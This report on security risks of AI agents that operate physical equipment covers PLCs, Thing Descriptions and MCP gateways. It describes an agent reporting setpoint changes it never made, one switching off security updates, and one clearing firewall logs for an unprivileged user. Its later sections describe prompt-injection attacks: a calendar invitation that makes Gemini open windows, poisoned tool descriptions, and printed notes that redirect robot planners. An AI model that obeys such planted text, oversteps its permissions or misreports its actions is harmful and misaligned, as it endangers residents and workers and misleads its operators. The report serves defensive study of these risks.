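# Security risks of AI agents that operate physical devices in homes and factories

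## How a software agent comes to operate a machine

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools, reads the results and continues until a task is done. Most agents work on code, documents and web pages. Some now also have tools that control physical equipment, so the text a model writes can unlock a door, warm a room or start a pump. One security risk is that the agent sends a wrong command, either because the model makes a mistake or because an outsider has planted instructions in its input. Another is that an outsider sends commands, either with a stolen password or to a machine that accepts them from any program on its network.

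Operational technology (OT) is the engineering term for the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines OT to include industrial control systems as well as the heating, lighting and door locks of ordinary buildings.

Agents already run some of this equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change settings on an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, which several research groups use daily to keep a test chamber very dry. The agents brought the chamber's temperature or dew point into the target band in 12 of 14 live runs. They could adjust only one setting per run, and ordinary software checked every command. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital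 Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents in a modular production system subscribe to events from the machines and respond with control commands.

### The controller's cycle

A water tank illustrates the parts that nearly all such equipment shares. It has a level sensor, an inlet valve, a controller and a camera. The tank has a floor area of 2 m² and a height of 3 m, so it holds 6,000 litres, or 20 litres per centimetre of depth. Operators normally keep it filled to 1.5 m, which is 3,000 litres. A maintenance agent is allowed to read the level and propose setpoints to the controller, but it has no tool that moves the valve directly.

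A sensor turns a physical quantity, here the height of the water, into a number. An actuator, here the valve, acts on the physical world. The setpoint is the value the controller is set to maintain. Suppose the setpoint is 1.50 m and the sensor reports 1.42 m. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, which gives a shortfall of 8 cm (160 litres), and opens the valve. It closes the valve when the level reaches the setpoint. Engineers call this a closed loop because the water the valve lets in changes the next reading.

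In a factory the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that tolerates heat, vibration and electrical noise. According to IEEE's *Programmable control*, the design dates from 1968, when a division of General Motors asked for an electronic replacement for its relay panels, and its basic cycle has not changed since. The PLC reads all its inputs, runs its program, updates all its outputs and starts again, typically within milliseconds. The manufacturer Rockwell Automation lists eight steps in its *Execution rules*, because the controller also exchanges values with other controllers, saves the values it must retain, processes messages and then sleeps until the next cycle is due.

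A setpoint that a person or software agent writes to a controller from outside does nothing until a pass of the program uses it, and the program may overwrite it on the next pass. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *PLCBench* that a PLC can accept a write that doesn't affect the physical process, so someone has to check both that the PLC accepted the command and that the command had a physical effect. They also note that manufacturers label commands differently, so an order to run a pump can have a name on one PLC and only a register number on another.

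Loops also nest, so the result of one loop sets the target of another. In Joo and Kim's plant, the chilled-water setpoint influences the temperature of the supply water, which influences the supply air, which influences the chamber. Changing one setpoint can therefore affect several machines. Operators normally change setpoints on a screen called the human-machine interface. An agent that proposes setpoints does this part of the operator's job, while the PLC continues to run the fast loop underneath.

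### The levels of a plant

Plant engineers sort this equipment with the Purdue model, a scheme of levels that runs from the machinery up to the business offices. The version below comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies. The last column lists the uses of AI that the agencies associate with each level.

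| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and control systems for one process or line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
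| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of process data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and agents, often on data exported from the plant |

The tank's sensor and valve belong to level 0 and its controller to level 1. The levels also guide how a plant divides its network into zones with controlled connections between them. A home has the same kinds of sensors, controllers and actuators, but usually lacks the layers that separate them from the internet.

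Office security focuses on the confidentiality and integrity of data, but in operational technology (OT), NIST ranks human safety first and protection of the process second. Plant operators often cannot restart a controller as office staff would restart a frozen server, because doing so would stop production. They plan outages days or weeks ahead and test software updates at length before installing them. NIST puts the life of office components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15, sometimes more. Many of the older machines lack encryption, error logs or password protection, and some have too little memory to add them. Such a controller may accept commands from any agent that can reach it, without checking who sent them.

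### The agent's loop

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, lists the parts of an agent system: a language model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning process. Zhou and colleagues describe how these parts work together turn by turn. The model receives the task and the history so far, then selects one action. A separate program, the runner, validates and executes the action and returns an observation, which is added to the history. The loop repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a preset limit.

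The model operates a device indirectly, by producing text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Other software turns that text into a message to the machine. The agent may get its list of tools from a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), or from a Thing Description, a machine-readable file that describes a device and is part of W3C's *Web of Things (WoT) Architecture 1.1* (2023).

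One of Joo and Kim's runs shows the loop on a real plant. The agent had to bring the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. It first raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when later readings showed the dew point nearing the top of that range. The PLC works in a similar way, but it finishes a pass in milliseconds, whereas the software that ran the experiment prompted the agent to continue every ten minutes.

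That gap in speed is the main reason why engineers place language models above the controller. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, consider a model in the cloud comfortable where each decision can take tens of seconds, and rule out the approach where a process demands a reaction within milliseconds. They leave the fast loop to conventional control and let the model propose changes from above. In their notation the prompt at time *t* is

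*p*ₜ = Φ(*x*ₜ, *f*ₜ, *R*(*K*, *x*ₜ, *f*ₜ), *h*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the state of the plant, *f*ₜ the fault that monitoring has detected, *R* a search that fetches the relevant part of the plant knowledge *K*, and *h*ₜ the feedback on earlier attempts. Φ assembles these into text. The model then draws a proposed action from a probability distribution:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *p*ₜ).

The sign ~ means that the language model's action is sampled, which accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of program. A PLC always computes the same outputs from the same inputs and stored state, while a language model can respond to the same prompt with different actions. Vyas and colleagues warn that an action may refer to a component that does not exist or exceed an actuator's limits. The prompt also has several sources, and anyone who can alter one of them can influence the action.

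Official advice is more cautious than these experiments. CISA and its partners describe language models as tools for levels 4 and 5, but Joo and Kim's agents changed setpoints on a PLC-controlled plant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. NIST's guide dates from 2023 and has little on AI. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed adding guidance on AI to the next revision.

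### Safety, security and physical commands

Security and safety have separate meanings here. Security means protecting information and systems, in particular against an adversary. Its classic aims are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and W3C adds that these should hold under attack as well as in normal operation. Safety, or more exactly functional safety, means preventing physical harm to people and property.

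A system can be secure without being safe, and vice versa. A heater with no password but with a mechanical cut-out is insecure and fairly safe. An agent with valid credentials and an encrypted connection can pass every security check and still send a setpoint that makes the plant unsafe. The two aims can also conflict, for instance when a forgotten password locks an operator out of a control panel during an emergency. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Hazardous plants often have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because a model can produce false information that sounds plausible.

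Physical commands can also cause damage that is harder to undo than damage to data. Someone can usually restore a deleted file from a copy, but no backup can undo a chemical release, a burst pipe or an injury to a worker. Many physical commands are harmless and easy to reverse, such as switching on a lamp. But a write to a controller looks much the same whether it dims a light or overfills a vessel, so an agent has to know the equipment to tell the two apart.

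Even when a command can be reversed, its physical effect may last for hours. The chamber in Joo and Kim's plant responds to a new supply-air setpoint with a time constant of about three hours. If it behaves like a simple first-order system, more than a third of an unwanted temperature change remains three hours after someone restores the old setpoint.

Commands must also arrive on time. A correct command to close a valve is useless if it arrives after the vessel has overflowed. NIST lists blocked or delayed information among the incidents that an OT system may face, since operators can lose the ability to monitor or control the process even if nobody has altered any data.

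Backups remain useful because they restore a controller's program and settings, but they do not bring back the water, the product or the machine. They may not restore confidence in the controller either. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, asks whether anyone can trust a backup when an intruder has been on the network for some time, and whether the operator can confirm that the restored system is safe. It also concludes that where safety depends on software, paying a ransom is often not an option, because there is no quick way to verify on a large scale that the attacker changed nothing else.

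### The misled agent, the erring agent and the attacker's agent

Harmful commands can come from a legitimate agent under someone else's influence, from a legitimate agent that makes a mistake, or from an agent that an attacker runs.

A misled agent works for its owner but follows orders from someone without the authority to give them. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text, images or sound in its input for instructions. Security specialists call the result a confused deputy, because a person with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act for them. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a user outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Such cases are hard to detect afterwards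 because the records show a trusted agent using its own account.

An agent can make errors without an attacker's involvement. In one of Joo and Kim's temperature runs, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. Other errors come from taking a goal too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require restarts.

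An attacker can use their own agent to operate a machine. Zhou and colleagues tested this with language models from five families in a hardware-in-the-loop set-up, which connects real controllers to simulated machinery. They connected each of four commercial programmable logic controllers to four simulated processes in turn. The agents received a harmful objective and the controller's network address, and had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered. In 75 of 240 attempts (31%), they brought the process into the harmful state and held it there. The agents already had access to the controller's network, which a real intruder would first have to obtain.

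Passwords and firewalls do little against a misled or erring agent, because it uses access that its owner has granted. A limit on the values it may send works against both. An attacker's agent has to get into the network first, so the network's defences have a chance to stop it or at least detect it. This distinction disappears if an intruder steals a legitimate agent's keys, because the attacker's agent then has all the trusted agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider such theft a particular danger where organisations share keys among several agents or never change them.

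## How device descriptions and tool servers expose machines to agents

Before an agent can propose a new level for the water tank, it has to find out that the tank exists, which commands it accepts and where to send them. Programmers traditionally write this information into each control program. With Thing Descriptions and tool servers, an agent can look it up while it runs, so an owner can add a machine without changing the agent. But the model receives only what the descriptions and servers pass on, and safety information can be lost before it reaches the model.

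*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete chain of this kind, built for ten simulated drones. Each drone has a Thing Description, a directory stores the descriptions, and a gateway offers the drones' functions to a language model through MCP. The model flies the drones by calling tools, without writing code. The tank could use the same chain.

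### Finding the tank

A small server in front of each drone registers the drone's description in the directory and updates it regularly. The agent searches the descriptions in the directory. For example, it could find a tank by searching for every device that reports a water level, without needing the tank's identifier beforehand.

W3C's *Web of Things (WoT) Thing Description 1.1* (2023) allows someone to host a description like the tank's outside the device if the device has too little memory or predates the standard. McCool and Reshetova (2018), in *Distributed Security Risks and Opportunities in the W3C Web of Things*, see this as a way to connect decades-old factory and building equipment without modifying it. But whoever writes such a description may never have worked for the manufacturer, and a later change to the machine can leave the description out of date.

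Another practical problem is that a device may have one address on the plant's network and another through a proxy. A description can list both, but McCool and Reshetova note that the local address works only on the plant's network and that a client cannot easily tell whether it is on that network.

### What a Thing Description contains

The description of the tank below is invented. It omits the line naming the version of the standard and the network address that precedes each path.

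```json
{
  "title": "Water tank 1",
  "securityDefinitions": {"login": {"scheme": "basic"}},
  "security": "login",
  "properties": {
    "level": {
      "type": "number", "unit": "m",
      "minimum": 0, "maximum": 3,
      "readOnly": true,
      "forms": [{"href": "/level"}]
    }
  },
  "actions": {
    "proposeSetpoint": {
      "description": "Propose a new target level",
      "input": {
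        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "target": {"type": "number", "unit": "m",
                     "minimum": 0.5, "maximum": 2.5}
        },
        "required": ["target"]
      },
      "safe": false,
      "idempotent": true,
      "forms": [{"href": "/setpoint"}]
    }
  },
  "events": {
    "highLevel": {
      "data": {"type": "number", "unit": "m"},
      "forms": [{"href": "/high-level", "subprotocol": "longpoll"}]
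    }
  }
}
```

A property is a piece of the device's state that a client can read and sometimes write. An action changes the state or starts a process. An event is a notification from the device, in this case that the water has risen too high. The types, units and bounds make up the data schema. The description lists no action for the valve, so an agent that relies on the description gets no tool for the valve.

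Each form gives the address for an operation and, where necessary, the method and data format. The example names no methods because the standard supplies defaults for HTTP, which are GET for reading a property and POST for invoking an action. The security entries specify that clients log in to the tank with a username and password. W3C requires every description to name at least one security scheme, but one permitted scheme, `nosec`, means the device has no access control. The file must not contain the passwords or keys themselves.

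The forms also bind the description to a network protocol. W3C's *Web of Things* site lists mappings for HTTP, CoAP (a lighter web protocol for small devices), MQTT (which sends messages through a broker) and Modbus (an old industrial protocol that addresses numbered registers). If the tank's controller used Modbus, the form would point to a register, but the agent would still see an action called `proposeSetpoint`.

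### From the description to a tool call

Under MCP, the agent's software requests a list of tools from a tool server and receives each tool's name, description and parameter schema, according to *DADL* (2026), a proposed language for describing tools. oneM2M, a standards partnership for connected devices, sets out a message flow in which the language model then selects the tool that seems to fit the user's request.

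Some program therefore has to convert the Thing Description into MCP tools. The open-source server in Glama's *WoT-MCP* does this in either of two ways. It can create a separate tool for each function, or it can offer four general tools that list devices, read properties, write properties and invoke actions on any device. For the tank the result would look roughly like this:

| In the description | One tool per function | Four general tools |
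| --- | --- | --- |
| Property `level` | `get_level` | `read_property`, with the device and property named in the call |
| Action `proposeSetpoint` | `proposeSetpoint`, with the range of `target` in its schema | `invoke_action`, with the device, action and parameters given in the call |
| Event `highLevel` | A resource to which the client can subscribe | The same |

Suppose the operators want 10 cm more water in the tank. With one tool per function, the model produces this call:

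```json
{"name": "proposeSetpoint", "arguments": {"target": 1.6}}
```

The tool server looks up the form, adds the username and password, and posts the value to the tank's address. The controller then lets in another 200 litres, but the reply to the call may arrive long before all the water has been added. Similarly, the gateway described by Iannoli and colleagues returns an acknowledgement when it has passed an action on to a drone. The agent then has to read a property or wait for an event to learn whether the drone has finished.

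The model's choice of tool is the least predictable step. Every tool description takes up room in the model's input, and oneM2M warns that the definitions for a large software platform can take well over 100,000 tokens. It considers language models "not very reliable" at choosing among many tools, and recommends that deterministic software make the calls when an agent needs more than about 20. The input space and the unreliable selection are both reasons to give an agent a few general tools.

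Even with accurate descriptions and few tools, a model can send the wrong command. In one of Iannoli and colleagues' missions, drones collected readings from four ground sensors, and the model had to switch on irrigation if the mean humidity was 57% or lower or the temperature was 30 °C or higher. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in nine of ten runs but decided correctly in only four. GPT tended to irrigate when it shouldn't have, while DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it should have. GLM 4.7 decided correctly in all ten runs with the same descriptions. These models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better, but the rule was very simple.

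### What the description leaves to others

W3C's *Web of Things (WoT) Security and Privacy Guidelines* (2019) call the Web of Things "descriptive, not prescriptive". A WoT description records the security a device already has and adds none. The rest of the file is also only descriptive. Software can use the bounds to validate a value, but the bounds alone don't make the controller reject values outside them. W3C calls the read-only mark a hint. Leaving the valve out of the tank's description hides it from a well-behaved agent, but if the controller accepts valve commands from the network, anyone who knows the address can still send one.

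So a program between the model and the machine has to check the model's calls. In the drone system, the MCP gateway compares each call with the tool's schema. The server in front of each drone then checks the action again, for instance by requiring a positive altitude for take-off. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) proposes a different protocol for small devices, designed around safety from the start.

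Fixed bounds are also crude, because whether a value is safe can depend on what else is happening. A setpoint of 2.5 m is fine while the tank is in service but dangerous while someone is working inside it. The standard's vocabulary has terms for minimum and maximum values, permitted steps and lists of allowed values. It has no terms for making a limit depend on another reading or for restricting how often a command may arrive, although manufacturers can add their own.

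Agents and gateways can also misread the mark `safe`. W3C defines a safe action as one that changes no internal state, so that a client may store and reuse the response. The mark does not indicate whether an action is physically dangerous. Neither switching on a reading lamp nor opening a chlorine valve is safe in this sense. ThingWire, an open-source gateway from Thing Descriptions to MCP, treats actions marked `safe: false` as dangerous and requires confirmation for them. This is cautious, but users must confirm harmless commands too, and people who confirm commands all day stop reading the prompts. The opposite error is worse. A manufacturer who takes the word in its everyday meaning might mark a heater's switch as safe, and the gateway would let the command through unconfirmed.

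An action is idempotent if a client can repeat it with the same input and get the same result. This matters when a reply gets lost and the agent tries again. Proposing a setpoint of 1.6 m twice leaves the setpoint at 1.6 m. An action that adds 100 litres of water is not idempotent, and sending it twice raises the water level by 10 cm instead of 5 cm.

### What can go missing in the conversion

If each function has its own tool, that tool's schema can include the range from the Thing Description. The general tool `invoke_action` has to accept parameters for every device, so its schema can't contain the tank's range. If the model drops a decimal point and sends 25 m instead of 2.5 m, the value passes a check against that schema. To catch the error, the server would have to check the value against the Thing Description. Both designs are vulnerable to unit errors because JSON Schema, the format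 MCP uses for parameters, has no keyword for units, and a validator that receives only a number can't tell whether it is in metres or centimetres.

General tools also make permissions less specific. A user who allows an agent to call `invoke_action` allows it both to switch on a lamp and to unlock the front door, unless the server distinguishes between these actions. A Thing Description can state separate access requirements for each form. But if the tool server logs in to all devices with its own account, every command reaches them from the same client, whichever agent or person gave it. According to *DADL*, MCP leaves authentication and authorisation to each server, and the first release of WoT-MCP has neither. ThingWire adds a list of permitted actions for each device, a command rate limit and a log.

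Alarms can also fail to reach the model. WoT-MCP stores events in a buffer and offers them as resources, so the model receives the tank's high-level warning only if the agent's software subscribes to those resources or reads them.

Tool servers can deliberately withhold some of a device platform's functions, which is useful for limiting what an agent can do. oneM2M distinguishes three levels of exposure. A server can hide the platform behind a few task-specific tools, allow basic operations such as reading and creating data, or give the agent nearly full control, including over access policies. An agent that can change access policies can remove its own restrictions, so a successful prompt injection would be far more harmful than with a server that only offers `get_level`.

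Another approach removes the server. Sherif Abdelwahab, a Microsoft engineer, presented the personal project thingctx at W3C's *Meetup 35*. It turns Thing Descriptions directly into tool calls and has a bridge to MCP for agents that need one. The owner doesn't have to run and maintain a server for each system, but loses a convenient place to check commands, so the check has to happen in the agent's own software or at the device.

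### What an attacker can learn from a description

A list of a building's devices, functions and addresses is useful to burglars as well as agents. McCool and Reshetova note that descriptions intentionally omit the software a device runs, but an attacker may still recognise the model from its set of functions and look up its known weaknesses. An attacker could also search for smart locks that are known to open with a physical trick. Descriptions also reveal private facts. For example, a baby monitor suggests that a young child lives in the home.

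Maintainers can run the same searches to find devices that need an update, with the advantage that they have legitimate access to every description. McCool and Reshetova therefore want to restrict access to the directory and the descriptions, but they note that other ways of finding devices, such as broadcasts on the local network, are harder to protect. They also warn about bridges that translate between protocols, because a bridge usually has to decrypt the data and encrypt it again. An MCP gateway is such a bridge, so an intruder who controls it can read and alter every command that passes through it.

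W3C's guidelines contain a fuller threat model, which designers can adapt to their own systems. Its assets include the descriptions, users' data, keys and the "controlled environment", meaning the physical surroundings that actuators can affect. Even a small leak can matter: the time at which someone last used a door lock may show that the owner is out. The attackers it considers are

- someone on the network who reads, delays, replays or injects messages;
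- an authorised user who wants more control than the owner intended, such as a hotel guest who tries to run the whole hotel's lighting;
- a visitor without access; and
- an author of malicious software.

When several companies run software on one device, it adds a company that tries to access another's data. It excludes manufacturers who plant back doors, installers who carelessly misconfigure descriptions or access rules, and attacks on cloud services and other equipment outside the Web of Things.

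The guidelines are from 2019, before language-model agents existed in their present form, and their threat model fits these agents badly. A misled agent has valid access and no hostile motive, so it matches none of the listed attackers. The threat model also excludes cases that matter for agents. Many agents run in a cloud service, a careless installer can give an agent far too many tools, and a dishonest manufacturer can hide instructions to the agent in a description's free text. Anyone who uses the threat model for an agent should include these cases.

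### Agents in CoAP networks

*Agentic AI Operation of Constrained RESTful Environments* (Jimenez, 2026) applies the idea to small devices that use CoAP, in a test home with 13 types of device in seven rooms. It is an Internet-Draft of July 2026, still work in progress, and expires in January 2027. The devices describe their functions in the Semantic Definition Format, which is similar in purpose to a Thing Description. When the agent starts, its software queries every device it detects and adds a line to the model's prompt for each function, giving the unit, the range and whether the agent may change the value. This cut invalid tool calls from about one in three to fewer than one in twenty, although Jimenez doesn't give the number of trials. The list grows with every device, so in a large building the software would need to give the model only the part relevant to the current request.

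The tool that changes a value also checks the result by reading the value back, and it returns the previous, requested and observed values together. Jimenez put this step in the tool because a model may skip the check or make up the result. The draft acknowledges that the check confirms only that the device stored the value, not that the value was a sensible response to the request.

Jimenez also sorts actuators by the harm they can do. The agent may operate lights, blinds and thermostats on its own, within safe bounds. It needs the user's confirmation each time for locks, alarms and anything irreversible. It gets no access to devices unrelated to the current request. The sorting depends partly on each device's description of itself, which Jimenez acknowledges the agent trusts, so a false description could put a device in the wrong group.

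For that reason, the draft calls for limits to be enforced independently of the agent, with a thermostat that refuses a dangerously low setting no matter who sends it. The published range is not enough protection, because the example prompt lists the thermostats as adjustable from 0 to 35 °C, and pipes can freeze in a home held at 0 °C in winter.

### Limits in the driver

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. The standard centres on a driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. Each driver offers simple read and write commands, such as getting or setting a temperature. Users can type in facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, or answer an agent's questions about them, in ordinary language. The driver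 then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that limits the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm.

Where these limits are set matters because an agent can reach the driver through MCP, typed commands or program code. For fast or long tasks, the agent can write a script that runs without calling the model at each step. Such a script would bypass a limit in an MCP server, but a limit in the driver would apply to all three routes, provided that nothing can reach the device without going through the driver.

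Anthropic's announcement does not explain how a limit described in ordinary language becomes a check in the driver, or who verifies it. If a user gives the wrong maximum speed, the driver may enforce it anyway. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) adds that the announcement gives no details of authentication, permissions for different roles, network isolation, protection of the driver against tampering, or logging. Anthropic says it will use the preview to develop further safety tests before making the standard open source.

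### How far factories have gone

Industrial suppliers are working to connect machines to agents. The OPC Foundation's *Introduction to W3C Web of Things* introduces Thing Descriptions to users of OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. Cumulocity's *Supercharging IoT with Agentic Systems* announces an open-source server for the company's device platform that uses Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), and claims that MCP shortens integration from months to days. Doosan Robotics is testing MCP on its robot arms, and Universal Robots plans to support it. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) describes how manufacturing agents can use MCP to discover and call machine functions at run time, without anyone coding the connection in advance.

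Few factories seem to let agents use such connections to change anything. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, write that most industrial deployments are in the earliest phase, in which agents watch for anomalies and people decide what to do. A typical agent might notice that a machine's failures depend on how many cycles it has run rather than how much time has passed, and recommend a new maintenance schedule. They expect agents to test their recommendations on simulated plants next, then to act alone in narrow processes where errors do little harm. Krans and Idzikowski work for a company that builds industrial control systems and give no survey figures, so this is an informed impression rather than a measurement. It does fit the other evidence, since Joo and Kim ran their live trials at a research institute.

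Krans and Idzikowski also report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on the factory floor on their own, often without company rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems. Plant managers may therefore not know which of their machines an agent can already reach.

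## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads, sees and hears

A PLC stores the tank's level as a number, and no value of that number can become a command. A language model, however, receives the owner's task, the tool descriptions, the readings and any documents as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). Markers show which parts came from the owner and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the owner's parts priority. But training doesn't guarantee this priority, so a sentence in a maintenance log can still influence the next action as if the operator had typed it.

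An agent sometimes needs to act on text that didn't come from its owner. If a log entry warns that someone is working inside the tank, the agent should stop proposing higher levels. Developers therefore can't solve the problem of hidden instructions by training a model to ignore every instruction in its data. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem "trust boundary confusion". The model has to decide which texts have authority, often without any evidence of who wrote them.

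### From a calendar invitation to an open window

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates how a calendar invitation can make Google's Gemini assistants operate physical devices. The attacker sends the victim an invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, its calendar agent fetches them, and the title enters the conversation. The instructions lead the central model to treat an ordinary later reply, such as "thanks", as a cue to open the windows. When the victim gives that reply, the model calls the Google Home agent with a correctly formed command, and the windows open. The command names a real device and comes from the victim's own account, so the systems that receive it have no basis for rejecting it.

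Google had tried to prevent this by letting only the central model start other agents and by keeping each agent's working context private. But the calendar agent has to pass its results to the central model, which is how the attack reached it.

The same method switched on a boiler and the lights. In other scenarios, Gemini deleted appointments, revealed the phone's location, leaked email subjects and streamed the victim over Zoom. The researchers describe 14 scenarios in all and demonstrated most of them on their own accounts. The table gives their risk ratings for the scenarios with the most direct effect on the home. The last column assumes that Google adopts all the main defences the researchers recommend.

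| Scenario | Impact | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening the windows | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
| Switching the lights | Moderate | High | Low |
| Streaming video of the victim | Critical | Critical | Medium |

Each scenario's impact is the worst of its four scores for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Opening the windows scores "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and "critical" for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident. Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%, although the paper gives 73%) rate as high risk or worse.

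The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and the victim's involvement. By the paper's criteria, the attacks on home devices score (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". None of the six factors measures how often the planted text works, so the rating reflects how easy the attack is to attempt. Some attempts will fail. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that the attack depends on the assistant retrieving the entry, which isn't guaranteed. Users can also set their calendars to accept invitations only from known senders, though this doesn't help against a former partner or a colleague.

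The researchers informed Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In June it reported that it had added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that detect injected prompts. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the attack had opened real windows. The statement also relies on Google's internal tests.

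The researchers estimated the lower risks in the table rather than measuring them in a second round of attacks. With the defences in place, they put the likelihood at (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would return the window attack to high risk. The researchers assume that an attacker would need several months to find a way round the defences, and the estimate would change if it took less than a month.

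### Tool descriptions, device names and logs

The text that describes a device can also carry instructions. Under MCP, the agent's software puts each tool's description into the model's input before the user asks for anything. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, hidden text in a description can make the model more likely to choose the attacker's tool or influence the values in the model's calls. An attacker can write this text in characters that don't appear on a reviewer's screen. For the tank, such text might lead the model to propose 2.5 m whenever someone asks for a little more water. A range check would accept 2.5 m because it is within the permitted range.

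Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often models follow poisoned tools. They tested 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, with 45 attack scenarios. Each agent had access to a legitimate tool server and a malicious one. The tools actually ran, and a decoy web server recorded what reached the attacker. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of tests. In 12.1% of these successes, a secret verifiably reached the decoy server. In most of the others, the agent called the attacker's tool, but there was no evidence of contact with the server. That contact matters when the attacker wants to steal files, but a call that unlocks a door does harm without it.

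Attack success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, whereas nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. The researchers filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected them all.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that more capable models were often easier to exploit on an earlier benchmark, MCPTox. Claude Fable 5's result shows that a more capable model need not be easier to exploit. Developers can evidently train a model that follows instructions well to also be careful about whose instructions it follows.

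Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios mainly aimed to steal files, and none tested Thing Descriptions. But if a gateway copies a device's free text into a tool description, a dishonest manufacturer can reach the model in the same way. Device names and logs usually arrive later, in the replies to tool calls, which the frameworks also pass to the model unchecked. Many systems log the username of a failed login, so an outsider can write to the log without logging in. A guest who is allowed to rename one lamp can put text in front of an agent that controls the whole house.

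### Signs and labels

Anyone who can put a sign in view of an agent's camera can try to instruct it. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot's workspace containing three coloured baskets and a printed note. They asked three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to plan how an arm should put a piece of fruit in the blue basket, but did not run the plans on an arm. In 5,400 trials with 20 notes, GPT-4o's plans followed the note's instruction 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B's 5.0%. All three models are well behind the current ones.

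Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked. Notes that imitated an order from an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. A detailed command could also make the robot easier to mislead. Notes with a different sorting rule had no effect when the command only named the correct basket, but they worked in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the command explained the sorting rule, apparently because there was then a rule to replace.

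The models also gave brief reasons for their plans, and 99.9% of the successful attacks involved a plan that mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore roughly a product:

P(success) ≈ P(mention) × P(compliance | mention).

For GPT-4o this is 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27, for Gemini 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 0.29, and for Qwen 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05. Gemini was more likely than GPT-4o to mention a note but less likely to obey it. A model that gets better at reading its surroundings can therefore become more vulnerable, unless it also gets better at deciding what to obey.

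A low attack rate can also mean that a robot ignores written notices in general, including real warnings. Chang and colleagues tested seven models on household tasks and image editing, using both misleading notices and useful ones, such as a warning that a microwave is out of use. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading notices and only 3.7% of the useful ones, although it could read the text.

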